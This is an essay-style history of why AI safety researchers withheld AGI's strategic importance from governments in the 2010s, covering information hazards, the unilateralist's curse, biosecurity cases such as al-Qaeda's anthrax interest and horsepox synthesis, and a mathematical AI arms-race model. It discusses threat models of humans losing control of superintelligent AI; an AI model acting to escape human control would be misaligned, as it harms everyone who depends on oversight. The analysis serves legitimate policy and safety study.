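# How AI safety researchers kept AGI from governments, and why they stopped

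## What was held back from governments, and for what reasons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In the 2010s a small field of researchers and donors thought that both might arrive within decades, that humans might lose control of such systems, and that the first state or company to have them might dominate all others. Many in the field avoided raising AGI, or its strategic importance, with governments, a practice referred to here as "the caution". It mostly ended after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2024 some of the same circles were talking to officials in terms of national security.

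A few institutions made up much of the field. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki on the field's history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), launched in 2013, studies threats to human survival, including AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and became its largest funder. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The charity 80,000 Hours gives career advice, so it had some influence over who went to work on AI policy and what they thought the job was. It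 belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The other four institutions have had close links to that movement.

### The word, the extinction claim and the power claim

A researcher who met an official in, say, 2015 could leave out any of three things.

The mildest omission was the word AGI. Researchers could discuss machine learning, automation, or accidents with autonomous systems without using it. They could also convey most of the content with Open Philanthropy's term "transformative AI", which means AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers could also leave out the claim that AGI could kill everyone (the extinction claim), or the claim that whoever builds it first gains decisive power over everyone else (the power claim).

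The extinction claim alone gives an official a reason to slow down, while the power claim alone gives a reason to hurry. An official who hears both may well hurry too, as a conversation at the US military academy at West Point suggests. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the risks of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, with cadets and staff there. The consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent such AI despite the danger, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Brian Tomasik quotes Chalmers's account in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing extreme suffering. Cadets do not make policy, and this was a single conversation, but the participants had just heard about the danger and still concluded that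 their country should not hold back.

The idea of transformative AI was already public. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from FHI, assumed that the first AI would be "very powerful and transformative", and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a bestseller. Cautious researchers therefore held back mostly by not pressing the idea on officials, who could have read about it themselves.

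### How a published idea can still be dangerous

The case for withholding emphasis rests on the concept of an information hazard, from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways knowledge can do harm. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a burglar might learn where a family keeps its money and when it will be home.

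An attention hazard is an information hazard in which drawing attention to an idea does harm, even if the idea is already public. Suppose that a certain bicycle lock opens with the barrel of a cheap pen, and that a few hobbyists have described the trick online. Thieves could already find it, but most have not looked, so a leaflet warning every household about the lock would alert them to it. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to search for the promising ones, so anyone who draws attention to a short list saves the adversary much of that search.

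Defence ministries have limited time and hundreds of speculative technologies to consider. The worry with AGI is that a visit from serious scientists who say it decides everything could make it a top priority.

In the same paper, Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also declined to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. His typology therefore gave the field terms for discussing discretion, but it did not establish whether discretion about AGI was wise.

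### Four reasons for keeping quiet

One reason for holding back was the fear that governments, if they understood the stakes, would start a race to build AGI first and give up safety for speed. Tomasik's essay, first written in December 2013 and revised until February 2016, is a rare record of this fear from the time. A friend had told him that if the idea of AI arms races became too widely known, governments might take it seriously and begin earlier, which would leave less time to prepare. Tomasik thought the point deserved respect. He cited the unilateralist's curse (when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides). If open discussion proved too dangerous, he suggested, one could promote international cooperation "without explaining why", since there were plenty of other grounds for it.

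He then tentatively took the other side, though he remained open to persuasion. His gut feeling was that talking was not too risky, because films had already made super-powerful AI familiar. He also thought that governments cannot design verification measures for a technology they do not know they are dealing with, and that if they began thinking decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less cause to panic.

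This fear applies mainly to the power claim. It is also much less compelling once a race has begun for other reasons, although one can still make an existing race worse.

**Some researchers feared premature or clumsy regulation**, in which officials would act before they understood AI. In August 2017, Zach Freitas-Groff asked whether work on AI safety should include outreach to the public, and he collected the answers in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). One answer was that regulation could restrict ethical developers and leave the field to bad actors, much as industries move to countries with laxer rules. Freitas-Groff noted that people say this about regulation in general and that he usually thinks the regulation is worth passing anyway, but he found it at least plausible that AI was an exception for the time being.

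This fear of bad regulation is in some tension with the fear of a race, in which governments would push AI forward too hard rather than restrain it badly. A person can hold both fears, since governments can make both mistakes, but they call for different remedies. Any AI company also has commercial reasons to voice the worry about regulation, so it is weaker evidence of motive when a company gives it than when a philosopher does.

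**Researchers had nothing specific to ask for.** Freitas-Groff's correspondents also told him that nobody yet knew how to program AI to be safe, so there was little to ask a legislator to do. They compared AI safety in 2017 to work on climate change in 1900. An official who asks what researchers want and gets no answer may decline the next meeting.

He was only half persuaded. He replied that the main developers could coordinate more, and that governments could regulate things that already existed, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and so build institutions that would be useful later. The reply seems right as far as it goes, though he concedes a good deal in it, since most of what he proposed could go ahead without anyone mentioning AGI. Of the four reasons, this one is the most clearly temporary. It stops applying once somebody has a proposal, so people who gave it sincerely should have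 become more willing to talk as proposals accumulated.

**Fear of looking foolish.** This is an example of what Bostrom calls a signaling hazard, in which what people say, or the fact that they say it, reveals or seems to reveal something about them. He observed that some topics attract crackpots, and that serious academics may avoid those topics for fear of seeming flaky, or may retreat into heavy formalism that crackpots find hard to imitate. Academics who do take up such a topic risk their reputations, but if they avoid it, society risks leaving an important subject to less able thinkers.

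This problem was acute for AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the field was closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, up to about 2012, and that the Singularity Institute took its present name and sold the "Singularity" brand in 2013. The subject was still not respectable in politics at the end of 2021. That year, Ozzie Gooen started a discussion on an effective altruism forum titled *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* One participant remarked that superintelligence "codes as dinner party/dorm room chat", meaning that it sells books but nobody in office acts on it. Another, who worked in data science, had never met anyone outside effective altruism who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades.

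Someone who keeps quiet out of embarrassment may be protecting a career, or may be saving credibility for a moment when it will count. The written record probably understates this reason more than any other, because embarrassment and concern about an information hazard both lead to silence, and the second is more flattering to write down.

### What the evidence can bear

People rarely record a decision not to say something. Researchers also discussed much of their strategy in private documents, partly because they worried about information hazards. The available evidence is therefore a few texts from the time and a larger number of later recollections.

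The texts from the time do not quite agree. Tomasik wrote that he had never heard anyone except one friend criticise people for talking too much about arms races in public. If there was already a norm against it, he did not know of it. By August 2017, Freitas-Groff described the "predominant view" among people working on AI safety as being that only research was useful for now, and that "even outreach to elites should wait". A norm may have hardened over those four years, but two writers with different acquaintances are weak evidence of a trend, and "elites" could mean business leaders and senior scientists as much as officials. Freitas-Groff's respondents gave him the regulatory reason and the lack of anything to ask for, but the fear of a race between governments does not appear in his list.

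Fear of an AI race is prominent in later accounts. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long written about this community, wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that a race was the big thing "all the alignment people were trying to avoid in the early 2010s". (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) By his account, the plan was to avoid hype and let DeepMind, the first big AI company, proceed slowly and get everything right. Then Elon Musk wrecked that plan by founding OpenAI in 2015.

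Alexander's passage is decent evidence that a well-placed observer remembered avoiding a race as a common aim, and restraint in publicity as part of the method. But it describes a race between companies, in which officials play no part, so it does not show that anyone withheld information from a government. He was also writing about a decade later, in a polemic against OpenAI, and a lost consensus made the company's conduct look worse, so his "all" should be discounted somewhat. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* has a similar limitation. It says its author once thought openness in AGI development was bad for humanity because it would lead to an intense race, but this concerns how openly developers should work rather than what governments should be told. Neither recollection can establish by itself why a particular person said nothing to a particular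 official.

Researchers were never unanimous about this caution, and there is no sign that the field formally adopted it. Tomasik leaned towards talking, Freitas-Groff partly dissented, and Chalmers had discussed the matter with serving soldiers. The closest thing to a written rule was the policy of nondisclosure by default that MIRI announced in late 2018, but it covered the institute's own research results, not whether to tell governments about AGI.

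Governments' lack of attention doesn't show that researchers were being cautious, either. Gooen began his 2021 discussion with that lack of attention. Companies were openly announcing that they meant to build AGI, and Musk and Bill Gates had publicly warned about advanced AI, yet he could see almost no official reaction: no politicians discussing AGI, no intelligence officers asking questions at conferences, no agency reports on scenarios. The explanations he gathered were that officials thought the companies were overconfident, that governments are incompetent, and that AGI would arrive too gradually to give one company a dominant advantage. All of these could be true even if officials had heard the argument and dismissed it. David Manheim added in the comments that some agencies might be watching but not free to show it, since the US Department of Defense, for example, is not allowed to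 respond publicly in ways that look like interference in domestic business.

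## Biosecurity as the model for discretion

Biologists had to decide what to do about dangerous knowledge well before AI researchers did. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until they could discuss its safety, and agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year. In the early 2000s, after two published studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that is easy to misuse. Those measures dealt with experiments and methods, but some biosecurity researchers argued that merely talking about a danger can bring it about, citing among other evidence a message that a terrorist leader wrote in 1999.

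### What al-Zawahiri wrote

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna of the Combating Terrorism Center, quotes it. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make. He advised Atef to look for a specialist and passed on a list of Western books and journal articles. The two men started a programme the following month, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

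Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, takes the remark at face value and connects it to a television broadcast from November 1997. In it, William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. Leitenberg considers that prediction greatly exaggerated and concludes that inflated warnings "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences".

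Pita and Gunaratna, however, say only that al-Zawahiri was "possibly" referring to Cohen. They also report that George Tenet, a former CIA director, dated al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition of al-Qaeda's leaders, who regarded such weapons as an obligation. Bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, the year before the memo. Pita and Gunaratna report that al-Qaeda set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction when it formalised its structure in the early 1990s.

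Al-Zawahiri's "only" can therefore hardly be right about weapons of mass destruction in general, but it may be right about biological ones. A group that already wanted such weapons could have learned from American officials that this kind was supposed to be cheap. If so, Western alarm directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons, which is an attention hazard, but a smaller one than the usual retelling implies. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), for example, states flatly that US concern prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme.

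The retelling also leaves out that the alarming claim was largely false, since al-Qaeda did not find the weapons simple to make. As far as Leitenberg can establish, it never obtained a pathogen it could use, and al-Zawahiri came to regard the early effort as a waste of money. Leitenberg objects to exaggeration, which is a reason to make warnings more accurate, not to give fewer of them. That remedy is hard to apply to AGI, because someone who sincerely believes that the first country to build it will dominate all others cannot tone down the claim without misrepresenting that belief.

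### Horsepox

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which a vaccination campaign had wiped out by 1980. Critics feared the work would make it easier to bring smallpox back. KPBS (2018) reported that the sponsor, the drug company Tonix, wanted a safer smallpox vaccine.

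Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research*, traces how news of the horsepox experiment got out. Evans described it at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and the journal *Science* reported it to a wider public that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. US rules on research with both benign and hostile uses did not apply, because horsepox was not on their list of pathogens and the funding was private. The decision was left to the publisher's own review committee, which judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

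Experts disagreed about how much harm publishing the horsepox synthesis did. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work would remain technically hard even after publication, which rules out some would-be misusers. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) partly blames the press coverage, which spread the dangerous idea efficiently by spelling out its implications.

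If coverage was part of the harm, the critics were adding to it. Lewis and colleagues noted later that year that publicly condemning a publication advertises it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most. Keeping quiet has drawbacks too. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that almost nobody reacted. That lack of reaction should please anyone worried about attention, but not anyone who wants governments to close the gap in the rules.

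Gregory Lewis, a biotechnology researcher at FHI, was more interested in how the decision had come about. In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), he asked whether the case was an instance of the unilateralist's curse. In a passage that Lentzos quotes, he imagined 100 scientists who each consider, impartially and in good faith, whether to synthesise horsepox. The virus stays unmade only if all 100 decide against it, so the outcome depends on the most enthusiastic scientist.

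Lewis's example only partly fits the real case. His scientists care only about humankind, whereas Tonix had a commercial interest. The paper's publication looks more like his example, since one willing journal was enough after two had refused. But Lentzos gives no reasons for the refusals, which may have had nothing to do with security.

### The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse

Lewis was applying an argument that three FHI philosophers, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, had circulated as a working paper in 2013. The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some step alone.

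Suppose that ten groups hold the same piece of information, that disclosing it would do harm, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging disclosure safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With five groups the chance is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. For N groups that each err with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The risk grows with the number of groups even if none is selfish or biased towards disclosure. The groups are as likely to overestimate the harm as to underestimate it, but the most optimistic group's estimate determines whether the information gets out.

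The result depends heavily on the groups judging independently. If the ten groups read the same papers and talk to the same people, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always reach the same judgment, the risk falls back to 10%. AI safety in the 2010s was a small and closely connected field, so the formula would probably overstate its risk for any given p and N.

One of the paper's historical examples is about whether to tell a government of a dangerous discovery. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He at first resolved to tell no one, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists did the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom and colleagues' account set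 off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that he was wrong to speak, and say it is perhaps too soon to tell.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which a person in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. Sharing information and reasoning is the obvious way to do this, but when the information itself is hazardous, consulting others spreads it. People can also discount their own optimism. Anyone whose decision would settle the matter should assume that everyone else considered the same question and decided not to act. In the paper's worked example, a lone agent can act whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but each of four agents should act only if the action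 looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral.

Since few people can do that calculation for a real decision, "The Unilateralist's Curse" also proposes deferring to the group. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impractical, imagine how one would go. Under the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," they remain free to think the group is mistaken.

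The most awkward objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In the 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses their concession against them. The post somewhat overstates the concession, since they said that the historical benefit of conformity was unclear and then offered explanations, one of which was that past scholars were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence.

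That explanation limits how far the principle can support the caution about AGI. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle makes matters worse in a group that is already too conformist. They also leave open whether everyone affected should have a vote or only those able to act. If AI safety researchers polled one another about whether to tell governments about AGI, officials and the public would have no vote.

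The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's cooperation, because the most pessimistic member can stop it. A single researcher could brief a ministry, but any one of the field's main institutions could have blocked a joint statement by declining to join.

### Working rules

The advice that grew out of these ideas is mostly about what to do before publishing. The entry on the curse on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, suggests deliberating with others before acting, using a group decision procedure, or adopting a norm of deference.

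Lewis and colleagues also want researchers to consider possible misuse before they start work, because by the time results exist it may be too late to contain them. Researchers should then estimate how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions, and disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. Besides publishing everything or keeping it secret, they can share in tiers, checking who gets access to what, or publish a finding without pointing out how to misuse it, so that readers have to work out the worst cases themselves. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when the degree of danger is uncertain.

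They are fairly frank about the drawbacks of such rules. In 2013 researchers who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence, saying that no antitoxin existed. Withholding the sequence also kept other groups from working on a treatment and made it harder to find out how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was new and that it resisted existing antitoxins.

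The norms could also be heavy-handed. *Bioinfohazards* (Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, 2019) described how people in effective altruism who were not already experts were encouraged to stay away from biological risks altogether. They were told that speculation might inspire terrorists or rogue states, and the cry of "Info hazard!" ended discussions without explanation. Such a rule is hard to correct because the people who obey it never learn the reasons for it, and so cannot tell when those reasons no longer apply.

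### Did the practice pass from biology to AGI?

Researchers at FHI, a small institute, were studying pathogens, AI races and the ethics of disclosure at the same time, and sometimes the same person studied all three. Bostrom wrote the typology of information hazards and co-wrote both the paper on the curse and *Racing to the Precipice*, FHI's 2013 model of an AI race. Anders Sandberg co-wrote the paper on the curse and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, four of whose five authors worked at FHI. Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the race model, wrote a technical report on the curse in 2012 and returned to the subject in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016).

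There is also at least one text that applies the idea directly, Brian Tomasik's essay on AI arms races, which cites the curse.

The dates suggest, however, that AI safety researchers did not simply borrow these ideas from biosecurity. Bostrom's typology appeared in 2011 and the working paper on the unilateralist's curse in 2013, while the horsepox dispute and the rules of Lewis and colleagues date from 2018. By then Tomasik had been writing about the danger of discussing AI races for several years, and Zach Freitas-Groff had reported the view that outreach to elites should wait. FHI turned older precedents from biology, such as Asilomar and the journals' screening, into general concepts that biosecurity and AI safety researchers then used in parallel.

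The borrowing from biosecurity became fully explicit in 2023, when *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviewed practice in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology to find rules for companies trying to build AGI. It recommended review boards for catastrophic risks, questionnaires before publication, and private time-stamped repositories for findings. It also used the unilateralist's curse to argue that if 90% of developers are careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to deploy powerful systems. The paper covers what companies should release and gives no guidance on whether to tell a government that AGI matters.

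The evidence that biosecurity influenced that narrower practice consists of shared people, a shared vocabulary and Tomasik's citation. None of these texts records anyone declining to brief an official because of what biologists had learned. The example probably had some influence on people who worked down the corridor from one another, but the evidence mainly shows a resemblance.

### How well the analogy holds

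A method for making a pathogen lets people do things that they could not do before. The importance of AGI, by contrast, is a judgement anyone can reach by thinking about what a machine able to do all human cognitive work would be worth. Lewis and colleagues reserve their highest level of risk for information that adds significantly to the capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. A briefing on why AGI matters would not help anyone build it, so it resembles Cohen's bag of sugar much more than the horsepox paper. The case for discretion therefore has to rest solely on the attention a briefing would draw to AGI.

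The biosecurity researchers' rules also favour silence less than one might expect. The researchers advise that easily discovered hazards can be shared widely when the bad actors are few and highly sophisticated, since such actors probably know already or will soon find out. Withholding makes more sense when the bad actors are numerous and unsophisticated, because they may struggle to come up with the idea themselves. The governments that could afford a race to AGI are few and have large intelligence services, so by this test it should have been fairly safe to talk to them. However, a government capable of finding something out may still not look for it, which weakens this argument.

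The biosecurity model is also hard to apply to AGI because it relies on telling defenders from attackers. A biologist can usually do this, and so can warn the health ministry without informing a terrorist group. With AGI, states are both the racers whom researchers feared and the only bodies able to regulate, so researchers can't decide whether to tell them by following advice to favour good actors over bad ones. Researchers might have partly separated the two roles by approaching arms control officials and avoiding generals, or by explaining that AGI could kill everyone without adding that it could bring dominance. But officials talk to one another, and they could easily infer the second claim from the first.

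Biology has this problem to some extent, since the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while bound by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbade it. The convention still gave other governments an agreed rule to appeal to, and they could only negotiate it by discussing the weapons openly with their rivals. AGI had no such treaty in the 2010s.

Several AI companies have announced that they are trying to build AGI, and they use that goal to recruit staff and raise money, whereas no firm advertises that it hopes to recreate smallpox. In the formula, at least one of the N agents is therefore certain to disclose, so the others cannot keep the idea secret by staying quiet. Their restraint can only affect how forcefully the idea is put to officials and by whom. That could still matter, because officials may dismiss a company's claims as salesmanship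 and take a warning from disinterested scientists more seriously.

The best reply in defence of the caution is that attention can change *when* a state acts, even if it cannot change what the state could eventually work out. Biological weapons were decades old when al-Zawahiri wrote his memo, and the literature was in libraries. If he was telling the truth, al-Qaeda ignored all of it until its enemies seemed worried. Other physicists were making the same discovery as Rotblat in 1939, but according to Bostrom and colleagues, his decision to speak started the British project. Lewis and colleagues add that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began its own programme. A few years' delay could matter a great deal to people who think they need the time to make AGI safe.

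The reply has merit, but not all of its examples support it well. Cohen was a defence secretary speaking on national television, which is a much stronger signal than a philosopher with an appointment at a ministry. The Japanese case, if Lewis and colleagues have the motive right, implies more than the reply's defenders would want, because there the signal was an act of restraint. If renouncing a weapon can start a programme, researchers who feared drawing attention to AGI should have been nearly as nervous about proposing a treaty as about describing what governments could gain from AGI. They would have had no safe way to ask governments for the cooperation that the extra time was supposed to allow.

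## The arms-race argument for silence

One early source of the fear that governments would race to build AGI was Carl Shulman's work on arms control. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009), then a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), took up a dispute over whether regulation could slow AI down and leave more time to make it safe. Sceptics said regulation would fail because countries compete with one another, and some pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

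Shulman and Armstrong (2011) later summarised the differences, most of which make a race more dangerous. With AI, a short lead could matter much more. A state that lags in drones can still use nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But a state with sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years could set off an intelligence explosion and leave its rivals many generations of technology behind. It might then be able to safely disarm even a nuclear power. Leads of that length are not unusual, since the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

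AI could also cause a catastrophe during its development. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong noted that many scholars were much less reassuring about AI. They thought developers could very probably avoid disaster with plenty of time and careful work under central direction, but a race might not allow that. The winner would get most of the benefit while everyone shared the risk of an accident, so each state would have reason to go faster than was good for them all. The states most optimistic or careless about the risk would tend to take the lead.

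States therefore have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but the AI treaty would be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large equipment that inspectors can look for. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member state. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish.

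The race Shulman and Armstrong describe begins only "if states do take AI potential seriously". A reader who accepts their account could easily conclude that researchers should delay that moment, though their summary doesn't advise keeping any of this from governments.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, whereas when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

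Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the next best by Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most about s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ/e, and the leader can take precautions up to that level without losing the race:

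safety = min(1, Δ/e)

risk of disaster = 1 − min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If a new team enters and comes within 0.1 of the leader, safety falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. The leader cuts precautions because the entrant is close behind, even if the entrant does nothing reckless and never wins. If enmity is instead lowered to 0.5, the original lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

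An entrant makes matters worse in this calculation only if it is close to the leader. If it comes in behind the existing runner-up, the lead and the risk stay the same. If it is so capable that it leads everyone by more than 0.3, the risk falls. To find out what an extra team does on average, Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. They do this for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With enmity at its maximum and µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

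| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages illustrate the paper's two main results, that more teams usually mean more danger and that teams are safest when they know least. They are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or e for real competitors. There are exceptions to the general pattern. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity and µ are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

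The second result, which Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard, concerns information about how capable the teams are. Despite its name, it is not an argument for keeping AGI from governments, because every team in the model already knows that AI is worth racing for. A researcher who persuades a ministry that AGI matters adds a competitor rather than telling the existing teams more about each other's capabilities. The case for silence therefore has to rest on the number of competitors, and perhaps on enmity, if states hate each other more than companies do.

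The paper's own recommendations mostly favour contact with governments. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects. Private researchers could do a little of this themselves, but they could hardly build trust between nations without talking to governments.

### From the model to silence

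The model supports silence only with three further premises:

1. States do not already know that AGI could be decisive.
2. Telling them would make them enter the race.
3. Their entry would add more risk than their regulation would remove.

For silence to work, states must also remain ignorant of AGI. If a company or a rival state will tell them next year anyway, a researcher who keeps quiet gains a year at most. Some people in the field thought that ignorance might last. A commenter on Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which he also posted on the forum LessWrong, wrote that most governments were "still in the process of noticing the internet" and might overlook AGI until too late. If that seemed to be happening, the commenter added, "we should probably encourage it."

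In the same discussion, the economist James Miller argued, in a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*, that rival nations might develop AGI as fast as they could even if they understood that haste could destroy the world. They might desperately want an agreement but face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off cooperating. His version of the argument is more worrying because it means that explaining the danger along with the prize would not help.

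Katzke and Futerman (2024) later challenged this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap*. A state has reason to race if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and if states rationally put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. If they are right, a government that understood both the advantage and the risks would have a strong reason not to race, and the main danger would come from officials who saw only the advantage. But a race can still happen even if it is self-defeating, as Miller's prisoner's dilemma implies. A researcher would need some confidence in officials' judgement to rely on this argument when deciding whether to brief them.

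The model has no regulator, and in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked Armstrong what he thought of adding one. If both teams in the worked example were companies in one country, and its government could hold them to a safety level of 0.8, the risk would fall from 70% to 20%. The government could also make the companies merge, which Armstrong and colleagues consider the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But if the runner-up were abroad, a national law would bind only the leader and might let a less careful rival win.

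Whether a government adds more danger than it removes therefore depends a good deal on who is already racing. Tomasik thought that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate. In the LessWrong discussion, someone pointed out that two countries would at least have a chance at treaties, and could reward or punish each other's conduct over time. Tomasik also thought that governments that recognised the problem might be able to impose moratoria on private development, but he worried that official interest would encourage private developers to speed up as well. In the model's terms, a government might remove several teams and leave one dangerous rival, or it might join the existing teams, and the formulas don't determine which is more likely.

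All three premises have to be true together. Someone who gave each of them a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, should put the chance that all three hold at only about 34%. That alone does not settle the matter, since a researcher who has kept quiet can still speak later, whereas nobody can withdraw a warning once an official has taken it seriously. This is a fairly good reason to wait when in doubt. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because treaties and regulators take years to set up and a late warning may leave no time for either. (Whether the premises held in practice is a question for later, once the record of what governments did is in view.)

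### When rivals are better off knowing

The table suggests that even after a race has begun, states would be safer not knowing about their rivals' progress. If so, researchers would have a reason to avoid discussing AGI capabilities even with governments that already cared about the subject. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that this result is much less general than it looks.

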